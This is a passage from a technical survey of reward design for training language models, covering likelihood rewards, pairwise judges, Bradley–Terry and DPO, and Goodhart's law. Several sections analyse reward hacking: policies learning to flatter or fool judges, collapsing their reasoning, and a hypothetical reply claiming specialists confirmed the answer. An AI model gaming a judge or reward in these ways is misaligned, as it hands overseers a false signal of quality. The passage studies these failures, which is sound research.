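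RLPR's reward scored about 0.90 on general questions, according to Gupta and Joshi, while a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a model trained as a verifier scored 0.69. On mathematics there was less to gain, because the rule-based checker and the trained verifier already scored 0.95 and 0.92. Even a scoring model with half a billion parameters beat the trained verifier on both kinds of question.

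AUC favours graded scores somewhat, because a checker that outputs only 0 or 1 produces many ties. A rule that accepted 22% of right answers and no wrong ones would have an AUC of only 0.61, though it would be hard to exploit, if slow to learn from. The test was small, with 50 prompts from each of two datasets and eight answers per prompt. All the answers came from one fixed model, and a reward can rank those well but still fail on the answers a policy generates after hundreds of updates.

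The training runs provide more direct evidence, because their benchmarks have answer keys. Yu's team trained on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and averaged accuracy over seven tests. RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based reward, 52.0% for a trained verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. RLPR's lead over the rule-based reward was larger on Llama-3.1-8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model (26.0% against 25.3%). VeriFree was also more sensitive to the prompt: in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, its score dropped by 8 points with one of three prompt templates. Comparisons across papers are less reliable because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the same method gets different scores from different evaluation graders.

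### Short answers and long answers

All of these tests used questions with definite answers. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, also tested the main variants on long answers. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, Alpaca contains general instructions, mostly with long answers, and NuminaProof contains proofs.

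Their yardstick for long answers was *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. They compared each run with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference directly, without reasoning. These are the results for the Qwen model:

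| Training | MATH accuracy, most likely tokens | MATH accuracy, sampled tokens | Perplexity of proofs | Reasoning before proofs, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact match | 56% | 55% | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56% | 53% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 57% | 47% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log probability | 57% | 44% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18% | 12% | 2.77 | 5 |

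On MATH, the choice of reward made little difference when the model always wrote its most likely token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model trained on log probabilities was 11 points less accurate than the one trained with exact match. The logarithm favours hedging, in which the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling picks a wrong one more often. JEPO did no better than the plain log-probability reward when the model always wrote its most likely token.

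On proofs, training with the plain probability as the reward did not improve the Qwen model at all. Before training, the model's average log probability was −1.18 per token, equivalent to a probability of 0.31. At that rate, a proof of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰³, and differences between such numbers are far too small to train on. GRPO would magnify them by dividing by their standard deviation, but the small constant added to the denominator would be far larger than the standard deviation itself. On Alpaca, the plain probability made the Llama model worse, raising its perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84.

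Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log probability is the only reward that works well in every setting. The sampled results weaken this conclusion, and mean token probability came very close to log probability on long answers. Perplexity is also a problematic measure for long answers, because it is almost the same quantity that the log-probability reward trains, measured on new examples. Lower perplexity shows that the model predicts reference proofs better, but not that it writes better proofs.

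### Why the reasoning disappears

With the log-probability reward, reasoning before long answers shrank to between 5 and 17 tokens, of which about 5 were formatting. With so little reasoning left to train, only the imitation part of the gradient still had an effect, and the results matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly. On mathematics problems, the reasoning also shortened at first but later recovered.

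The initial drop has a fairly clear cause. Before training, the reference was more likely when it directly followed the question than when generated reasoning came between them. Among attempts at the same question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log probability, so the quickest way to raise the reward was to shorten the reasoning.

It is less clear why the reasoning never came back. The team tried three remedies:

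- A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning longer, but the reference became less likely.
- A penalty for reasoning below a set length, between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- They first trained the model to write good answers after existing reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final perplexity was no better than that of supervised fine-tuning.

They suggest two explanations. Useful reasoning may take longer to learn than brevity, because it is hard to tell which tokens in a long text helped. Or a long answer may give the model enough room to work things out internally as it writes, in which case written reasoning adds little. Neither explanation has much support yet. They also report that JEPO's developers did eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after training for about ten times as long with larger batches. The reasoning may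 therefore come back with enough training, but this would take much more compute.

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) address the difficulty of telling which tokens helped. They use the log probability of the reference as the reward and adjust the credit each reasoning token gets. To do this, they show the model the correct answer and compute the probability it then gives the token. The token gets more credit if this probability is high compared with the one the starting model gives without the answer. They limit the adjustment so that it can't turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

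They measured accuracy by exact match on eleven tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In their main comparison, the averages were:

| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log probability with token credit | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The log probability alone helped only on the general tests. Token credit seems to have helped in mathematics and science, but more than half of that gain comes from one test of 40 competition problems, on which the model solved 12 instead of 8. These tests also have short answers, so they don't show whether token credit would preserve reasoning before long answers.

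Long-form writing is the least explored use of likelihood rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention a method by Gurung and Lapata that derives its reward from an unlabeled collection of books. The approach is attractive because any existing text can serve as the reference, but that text is only one of many good continuations.

### Paraphrases

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives an example of the paraphrase problem. The question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". If the policy answers "Quantum physics is not deterministic", an exact-match checker rejects the answer even though it is correct.

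A likelihood reward can also penalize a correct answer for its wording, though this is harder to notice. Suppose the reference answer is "No" and the reward is the probability that the model writes exactly that. After one piece of reasoning, the model is 95% sure of the right answer, but it splits that probability between "No" (0.30) and a full sentence with the same meaning (0.65). Another piece of reasoning leaves it confused, with 0.40 on "No" and 0.60 on "Yes". The sound reasoning earns 0.30, less than the 0.40 earned by the confused reasoning.

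This may not matter much for short answers, since the policy can learn to answer in the form that the references use. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers improved VeriFree only slightly. But medical advice has no standard form, so a reply that sends the father to a doctor in different words from the reference's might receive a lower reward than a vague reply that shares its phrasing.

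Xiao's team propose a reward that scores the policy's own answer. It asks how likely the reference is, given that the policy wrote answer a:

reward for a = [ sum over attempts j of π(a | zⱼ) · π(y\* | zⱼ) ] / [ sum over attempts j of π(a | zⱼ) ]

Here zⱼ is the reasoning from attempt j. An answer scores well if the reasoning that makes it likely also makes the reference likely. Suppose there are two attempts:

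| Answer | Probability after attempt 1 | Probability after attempt 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The paraphrase now gets almost as much reward as the reference, without a judge to declare them equivalent. But the reference's reward drops from 1 to 0.46. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward still equals the exact-match rate, so any reward for paraphrases must be offset by a lower reward for exact matches.

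The method also gives credit to near misses. For a problem whose answer is 14, their model's answer of 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received 0.00004. They attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14. But for a counting problem 13 is wrong, and it still received over 40% of the reward for the right answer.

Training with this reward worked well on questions with definite answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 questions from outside mathematics. The reward gave higher average accuracy than exact match, a rule-based checker, a trained verifier or VeriFree, and combining it with the rule-based checker worked better still. When they trained on mathematics, it was about as good as rules.

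### Bad references and changing scorers

A judge that reads the reference may notice that it is absurd, and a developer can tell the judge to look for errors. A likelihood reward has no such safeguard. If the reference says that the father can wait until Monday, reasoning that leads to this advice gets the highest reward.

Bad references are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. They also describe a mathematics experiment that used a model's own mistakes as references. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when these mistakes made up 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. That experiment used a checker, but VeriFree should be similarly vulnerable because it has the same objective as an exact-match checker.

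The harm from a wrong reference probably depends on the form of the reward. When the reward is the plain probability of the reference, training mostly ignores wrong references to which the model assigns a tiny probability, but plausible errors still affect it. When the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the imitation term has full weight for every reference, so implausible errors affect training too.

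The scoring model is another source of uncertainty. VeriFree scores with the policy itself, so the reward for the same reasoning changes with each update. The model that Dash and colleagues used as both policy and judge learned to answer Yes to everything. A likelihood reward rules out this failure because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If only one short answer is correct, a higher probability for the reference means that the policy answers that question correctly more often.

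With long references, the reward can rise even if the reasoning doesn't improve. If the replies in a medical dataset all open with a sentence of sympathy and end with a list, the model will learn this format, and every reference will become more likely whatever the reasoning contains. GRPO cancels out an increase that all attempts share, but a developer who watches the average reward rise may conclude that the medical advice is improving. RLPR's comparison with the score for no reasoning is a better guide because it shows how much the reasoning contributes.

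In their discussion of likelihood rewards, Gupta and Joshi name no case of a policy finding a trick phrase to exploit them, as policies do with judges. But they cite only three studies there, and those mostly concern short answers. The loss of reasoning that Kwiatkowski's team observed comes closest to an exploit, since the model raised its reward in the easiest way and stopped doing what the training was meant to teach.

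### Likelihoods without a reference answer

A developer can reward a policy without any reference by rewarding agreement with its own majority answer, or *self-certainty*, the model's confidence in its own output. Nothing outside the model then limits what it becomes confident about. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which a policy exploited a frozen copy of the scoring model near step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the policy kept working for 150 steps. But self-certainty training collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, so letting the scorer change does not reliably solve the problem.

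Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, derive a reward from a written preference, such as "use concise language". For each token, they compare the model's probability with the preference in the prompt and without it:

reward = β · log [ p(token, with the preference) / p(token, without it) ]

If the preference is for plain language, the word "serious" might have a probability of 0.30 with the preference and 0.10 without it, which gives a reward of 1.1β. The word "subdural" might fall from 0.10 to 0.02, which gives −1.6β. MATO adds up these rewards as the model writes and gives more weight to preferences that the text so far reflects poorly. It never updates the model's weights, so it provides no evidence of how the reward would hold up in training.

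Luo and colleagues tested whether the reward tracks how well a response satisfies each preference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the responses, and the reward agreed with their ranking of the preferences 66–72% of the time. It identified the best- and worst-satisfied preferences in 76–83% of cases. These figures measure agreement with the model judges rather than with true utility.

In one MATO example, the task was to write a sentence with vivid imagery using the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". The unaided model strung the words together: "The bench kid line ride sit." MATO's output began with the same string, then called it "a vivid scene" of children, bicycles and benches. The style score rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. A request for vividness probably makes the word "vivid" more likely, so naming a requested quality in a text can raise this reward even when the text lacks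 that quality.

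## Pairwise preferences as rewards

A pairwise judge reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Christiano's team collected choices like these because people could say which of two clips looked better without scoring either. Comparison may help language-model judges in the same way. A judge that scores replies in separate calls might give one reply a 7 and an equally good one an 8 because its standard shifted between calls. If it reads both together, it can apply one standard to both.

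*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured this effect by repeating each judgment. The reward varied less when the judge ranked answers together (average variance 0.016) than when it scored them separately (0.026), but lower variance doesn't mean the judgments were correct.

### When comparing beats scoring

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the best evidence for having a judge compare responses rather than score them. The judge, GPT-5, scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. On 7,000 pairs, its scores tied 59.8% of the time, but when it compared the same responses directly, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time. Picking by score achieved 21% of the improvement a perfect selector would make over random choice, while picking by comparison achieved 61%.

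These figures are somewhat inflated, since 500 of the pairs compared an ordinary response with a deliberately unhelpful one. Comparisons also didn't always help when the judge had to choose among four responses. The scores were the numbers the judge wrote down. Expected scores, which use the judge's probabilities, would break many of the same ties, so they may give part of the advantage without comparisons.

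Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a serious drawback to having a judge compare replies in pairs. They took replies that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the replies separately. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts were open-ended, so some of the rewrites may really have been better. But in a second test, the judge assessed only formatting, and a program had confirmed that both replies followed every formatting instruction, so they should have tied. Separate scores tied on 85–93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied on only 2–7%.

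Repeating a comparison can also change the winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The models' scores for the two responses in a pair differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average.

I think ties explain most of this disagreement.

 

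A judge comparing two outputs nearly always picks a winner. This reveals differences in quality that equal scores would hide, but when the outputs are equally good, the choice depends on something else, such as tone, order or chance. Developers can address order effects by running the comparison twice with the outputs swapped, but this doesn't correct a bias toward assertive replies. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites evidence that replies written to fool a judge succeed more easily when it scores them one at a time than when it compares them.

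### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods that turn choices into rewards use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a number r and assumes that the difference between two numbers determines how often one output beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the same logistic function that turns a judge's Yes–No margin into a probability. To fit the numbers, a developer minimises this loss over a set of recorded choices:

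loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

| Reward difference | Chance that the higher-rated output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. A difference of 1 between their rewards gives an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a difference of 0 and 0.67 for a difference of 2, so the fitted difference is close to 1. If A won all 100, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and the difference would increase without limit unless something else, such as early stopping, prevented it.

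Pairwise choices don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 for two replies predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101, and the added constant can differ for every prompt. A high reward therefore doesn't mean a reply is good enough to send. If both replies tell the woman to wait until Monday, the model can still give one a much higher reward than the other.

The missing constant also makes it hard to tell when a reward model is unsure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that several reward models may disagree about a reply's score only because each learned a different constant. They instead trained a model that reads both outputs and estimates the difference in their scores, which is all GRPO needs. With this model, they could send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.

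The main assumption is that one number per output is enough. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two differences of 1 add up to 2, so A must beat C 88% of the time. Real judges need not be this consistent. (The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to full rankings, by treating a ranking as a choice of the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on.)

### Reward models and DPO

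The oldest way to use the fitted numbers is to train a reward model that predicts r for new outputs, as Christiano's team did. The model needs comparisons only during training. Afterwards, it can score an output without comparing it to another, and reinforcement learning uses that score like any other.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the objective with a KL penalty, in which β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximises this objective is:

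π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / constant

Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + another constant

The second constant depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. That leaves a Bradley–Terry loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(winner)/π₀(winner) ] − β · log [ π(loser)/π₀(loser) ] )

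Suppose β = 0.1, and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the implied reward difference is only 0.14, and the implied chance of winning is 53%. Reaching 73% takes a gap of 10 nats between the logarithms, which is only about 0.05 nats per token over a reply of 200 tokens.

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the winner is relative to the loser. It therefore falls even if the winner's probability halves, as long as the loser's falls further, for example to an eighth of its earlier value. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody compared. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it has no preference labels for the new kinds of reply that the policy starts to write.

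### Win rates within a group

GRPO already samples several outputs per prompt, so a judge can compare them. Each output's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins, with ties counting as half. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this as one of its methods for training models to write research reports. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls to the judge, while scoring each output separately takes eight. Training took 88.6 hours, compared with 11.5 with separate scores. The policy trained on win rates led at first, but the best method based on separate scores had caught up by the second pass through the data.

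Every comparison hands out exactly one win, or two halves. The 28 comparisons therefore produce 28 wins, and each of the eight outputs takes part in seven, so the average win rate is 28/56, or one half. It is one half on the first step of training and one half on the last. If the judge's choices put all eight outputs in a clear order, the advantages are also the same every time:

| Rank | Win rate | Advantage |
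|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.43 to 0 | −0.20 to −1.43 |

This table would look the same whether all eight replies were excellent or all eight were dangerous. The reward curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and Yang's team relied on a separate benchmark instead. A developer can also compare new outputs with saved outputs from the starting policy, since that win rate can rise as the policy improves.

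A policy can keep learning while its reward curve stays flat. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO keeps pushing outputs to beat the rest of their group, even though this can't change the group's average reward. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that this competition can improve the policy. If outcomes are deterministic and the verdicts are correct, then whenever a little probability moves from the policy's current choice to a better one, training moves more probability to the better choice.

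Other methods compare a group with fewer calls. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes picking one output at random and comparing the other seven with it. This takes seven calls, but if the chosen output is the best of the eight, the other seven all lose and the comparisons don't show how they rank against each other. Yang's team ran knockout tournaments, which also take seven calls each, and repeated them to get finer rewards. A judge can also rank all eight in a single call, although long lists make its position bias worse.

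Win rates also don't measure how much better the winner is. Suppose one policy sends everyone with a head injury to a doctor, and another tells them to rest at home. Resting might be slightly better for nine people in ten, because they avoid an unnecessary trip (+1), but disastrous for the tenth (−20). It would then win nine comparisons out of ten, even though its average value relative to seeing a doctor is −1.1. In Yu's simulations of a choice like this, training on comparisons picked the worse option in all 20 runs. GRPO with ordinary numerical rewards did too, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks rare large losses. Training without that division picked the better option every time.

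A Bradley–Terry reward model can make the same mistake if it can't distinguish the tenth person from the other nine. With these values, resting would win about 66% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.73), so the model would give it the higher reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case, in which a reward fitted to preferences can differ from the average true reward even with unlimited data.

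### A judge for a lunar lander

Yu also tested whether comparisons could teach a requirement that a hand-written reward left out. The task was LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft must land gently on a pad. The policy was a small neural network, and the judges, two of Google's Gemini models, read text descriptions of each flight.

Before any training, Yu checked the judges against the simulation's own reward. The smaller judge ordered 57% of pairs correctly when it scored flights from 0 to 10 and 65% when it compared two directly. For the larger judge, the figures were 55% and 66%. The larger judge's scores were worse because it gave most flights either a very low or a very high number, so half the pairs tied. Some of the apparent errors arose because the simulation withholds its landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, which the written goal never mentioned.

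For the training test, Yu added a rule that the craft must finish on the left half of the pad. The rule was in the judge's instructions but not in the hand-written reward. Eight flights began from the same position, and every 20 steps the smaller judge ranked descriptions of what happened from that step on. Each action's reward was its win rate over the flights still in progress.

The judge looked ready. It preferred the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. Yet in the first five training runs, the craft crashed in every episode. An untrained policy almost always crashes, so the judge was mostly comparing one crash with another, and the descriptions didn't include the craft's speed or whether its legs had touched the ground. A near-landing and a high-speed impact could look much the same. Yu added these details and ran the training again:

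| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, among flights that didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Correct comparisons, computed from the full objective | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge with the first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge with fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

So the judge conveyed the missing rule in all five runs, but the policy became much worse at landing, and 43% of flights ran out of time. The fuller descriptions raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes only from 74% to 78%, and its accuracy on similar crashes stayed close to chance. It's a little surprising that such a small gain led to some landings where there had been none, and five runs with widely varying landing rates are too few to explain why.

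Errors on close pairs can do less harm than this. Yu corrupted about a quarter of otherwise correct labels on the original task. The average score fell from 262 to 70 when the errors were random, but only to 258 when they were concentrated on near-ties. A policy can still learn from clear comparisons if it produces enough of them, but early in the judge's runs, the policy mostly produced similar crashes.

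### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer reply A to reply B because A is clearer, B to C because B is kinder, and C to A because C is more complete. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. In a group of these three replies, each wins one of its two comparisons, so every win rate is one half, every advantage is zero, and the comparisons don't change the policy. A Bradley–Terry fit would also give the replies equal rewards, as if the judge had no preference between them.

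The signal returns when the replies are not equally common. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of A, two of B and two of C, and identical replies tie. A's win rate is 0.50, B's is 0.36 and C's is 0.64. C gains because it beats A, the most common reply. Once C becomes common, B has the advantage, and once B becomes common, A does. The policy can cycle indefinitely. Gao, Shi and colleagues describe this part of the update as rotational, meaning that there is no single quantity it increases.

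*Nash learning*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a reply, and its payoff is the probability that the judge prefers that reply. The goal is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. For the symmetric cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each reply a third of the time. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, it writes A 1/7 of the time, B 2/7 and C 4/7. Each reply wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture.

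The equilibrium exists even when there is no consistent ranking of replies, but ordinary win-rate training may cycle around it without getting closer. Nash learning adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which helps training converge. Without that penalty, if one reply beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to always write that reply.

Whether a mixture is desirable depends on what caused the cycle. If three good replies have different strengths, splitting the probability among them can be reasonable. But if the judge wrongly preferred C to A because C sounded more confident, the equilibrium still gives C some probability.

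### People who disagree

Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank a short reply, a warm reply and a detailed reply:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Warm | Detailed |
| 2 | Warm | Detailed | Short |
| 3 | Detailed | Short | Warm |

Two of the three raters prefer the short response to the warm one, two prefer the warm response to the detailed one, and two prefer the detailed response to the short one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred in every pair, although one response in each pair is actually preferred 67% of the time.

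Pooling comparisons loses information even with only two replies. If A wins 60% of comparisons, the fitted reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. The difference also doesn't reflect how much each person cares, because every choice counts once. For example, most readers might slightly prefer a reply without a Spanish translation because it is shorter, while the others can't understand the reply without one.

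The KL penalty affects how the policy handles the disagreement. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes A 60% of the time, which happens to match the population. With β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time and rarely writes the reply the minority prefers. If the data record who made each choice, the reward can depend on the person, and the model can learn that different people want different replies, which a single pooled reward can't capture.

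Developers can also reward a policy for reproducing the spread of human opinion. Gao, Shi and colleagues tried this with a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with recorded human answers. Each sampled answer received more reward if many people had given it, and less if another answer in its group was the same. In a group of two, matching answers lose the same amount, so the penalty cancels when GRPO compares them. The policy was therefore rewarded only for popularity and collapsed onto the majority answer. Its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward instead reduced the error to 0.08.

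## Theory of optimising an imperfect reward

When a judge gives a reply 8 out of 10, part of that score reflects how useful the reply is, part reflects the judge's fixed tastes, and part is chance. In their study of rubric rewards, Wang and colleagues write the score as a sum, and the same sum works for any surrogate reward:

surrogate reward = true utility + bias + noise

The judge's error consists of bias and noise. *Bias* is the part that recurs whenever an output has the same feature, and *noise* is the part that changes from one judgment to the next and averages zero.

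Suppose a judge adds half a point to any reply that opens with "In my experience as a clinician", and its scores also vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. In a single comparison, chance easily hides the effect of the phrase. Over 400 replies with the phrase and 400 without it, the difference in average noise has a standard deviation of only 0.07, while the phrase still adds 0.5. Reinforcement learning averages over many replies in this way, so it learns the bias, and the noise mostly slows it down. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring reply without any such averaging, so it often selects a reply whose score was raised by chance.

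GRPO cancels out any bias shared by all replies to the same prompt, so bias matters only if it differs between them. Wang's team define reward hacking as average bias rising during training while average true utility stalls or falls.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how often extreme errors occur.

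### When optimisation still helps

Suppose that utility and error are independent across the policy's replies and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the surrogate reward, has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so for best-of-16:

average surrogate reward of the chosen reply = 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50

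average utility of the chosen reply = 2.50 / 2 ≈ 1.25

Utility accounts for half of the surrogate's gain because utility and the error have equal variance. In general, utility's share of the gain is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had four times the variance of utility, utility would increase by only a fifth of the gain, or about 0.79.

The score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two, but utility does improve, at a KL divergence of only 1.84 nats. A perfect judge would have raised utility to 1.77. Best-of-1,000 selection raises the surrogate reward further, to 4.58, and utility to 2.29, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

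*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. If utility has no upper limit, utility and error are independent, and both are *light-tailed* (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened towards zero.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If this probability is 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand replies, and an error above 1,000 once in a billion. With a standard normal error, a value above 10 would occur about once in 10²³ replies.

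Now take a policy that writes those one-in-a-billion replies 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Their errors average 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15. The KL divergence is roughly:

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.16 nats

With a normal error, raising the average by 15 would take about 112 nats. With a heavy-tailed error, the same gain takes less divergence the further into the tail the policy goes. A policy that writes replies with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times gains 15 points of reward with a divergence of less than 0.003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen reward while staying within any chosen divergence above zero. If utility itself is light-tailed, a policy so close to the starting one can't have much more utility, and the KL penalty is too small to prevent the policy from being chosen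 for its high reward.

Selecting replies by score fails in the same way. The score is utility plus error, and when the error has a much heavier tail than utility, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error, because a moderately large error combined with moderately high utility is less likely. As the cut-off for acceptance rises, the average utility of the accepted replies returns to the average before selection.

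These theorems show that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. An upper limit on the reward also rules out the extreme case. Scores from 0 to 9, probabilities and win rates all have an upper limit, and log probabilities never exceed zero.

Bradley–Terry reward models have no upper bound on their scores, so Kwa's team examined two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normal. The team also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This string was so improbable that generating it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, but heavy tails don't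 look like the main danger for current judges.

### Errors that depend on quality

Independence between error and utility is much harder to defend. Gao and colleagues measured true utility rising and then falling. Kwa and colleagues point out that it should not have fallen if errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. They suspect that the errors depended on utility, and they give an example in which a small dependence is enough to cause a fall.

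Utility again follows a standard normal distribution. The judge makes no error on very good or very bad replies, those with utility above 1 or below −1. On the mediocre replies in between, its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so a check for average bias would find nothing wrong. Working the example through for different cut-offs gives:

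| Lowest score kept | Average utility of the replies kept |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

At a cut-off of 3, mediocre replies with large errors make up 97% of those kept, and they crowd out the few that are really good. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high cut-offs as 0. It appears to be 1, because the best of the mediocre replies need the least help from error, but utility stops growing in either case.)

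Judges' errors depend on the quality of the model being judged. The reference-free judge that Gupta and Joshi describe missed a far larger share of the strong models' mistakes than of the weak models'. As training makes a policy more capable, its remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for the judge to catch.

### A judge that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a judge makes only one kind of mistake: it accepts any reply that consists of the claim that a team of specialists has confirmed the answer. On a particular prompt, the starting policy behaves like this:

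| Output | Share | True utility | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Claim about specialists | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The judge is right on 99% of outputs, and the average reward of 21% is close to the average utility of 20%. But a policy that always writes the claim gets a reward of 100% and a utility of zero, because the judge is wrong about every output. A policy that always answers correctly also gets a reward of 100%, so the reward can't distinguish the two policies.

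Training does not have to end at the worthless policy. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of both accepted outputs by the same factor, so on this prompt correct answers stay 20 times as common as the claim. But if the policy starts with 0.1% correct answers and 1% claims on a harder prompt, the claim ends up ten times as common as correct answers. The same claim also works on every prompt, whereas each correct answer takes different work, so a policy that learns to make the claim on hard prompts can start making it on easy ones.

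The outlook worsens if the judge slightly prefers the worthless output. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a policy that mostly writes good outputs and occasionally writes bad ones that the surrogate overrates by a margin γ. With β as the price of KL divergence, the optimal policy has:

odds of a bad output = starting odds × exp(γ/β)

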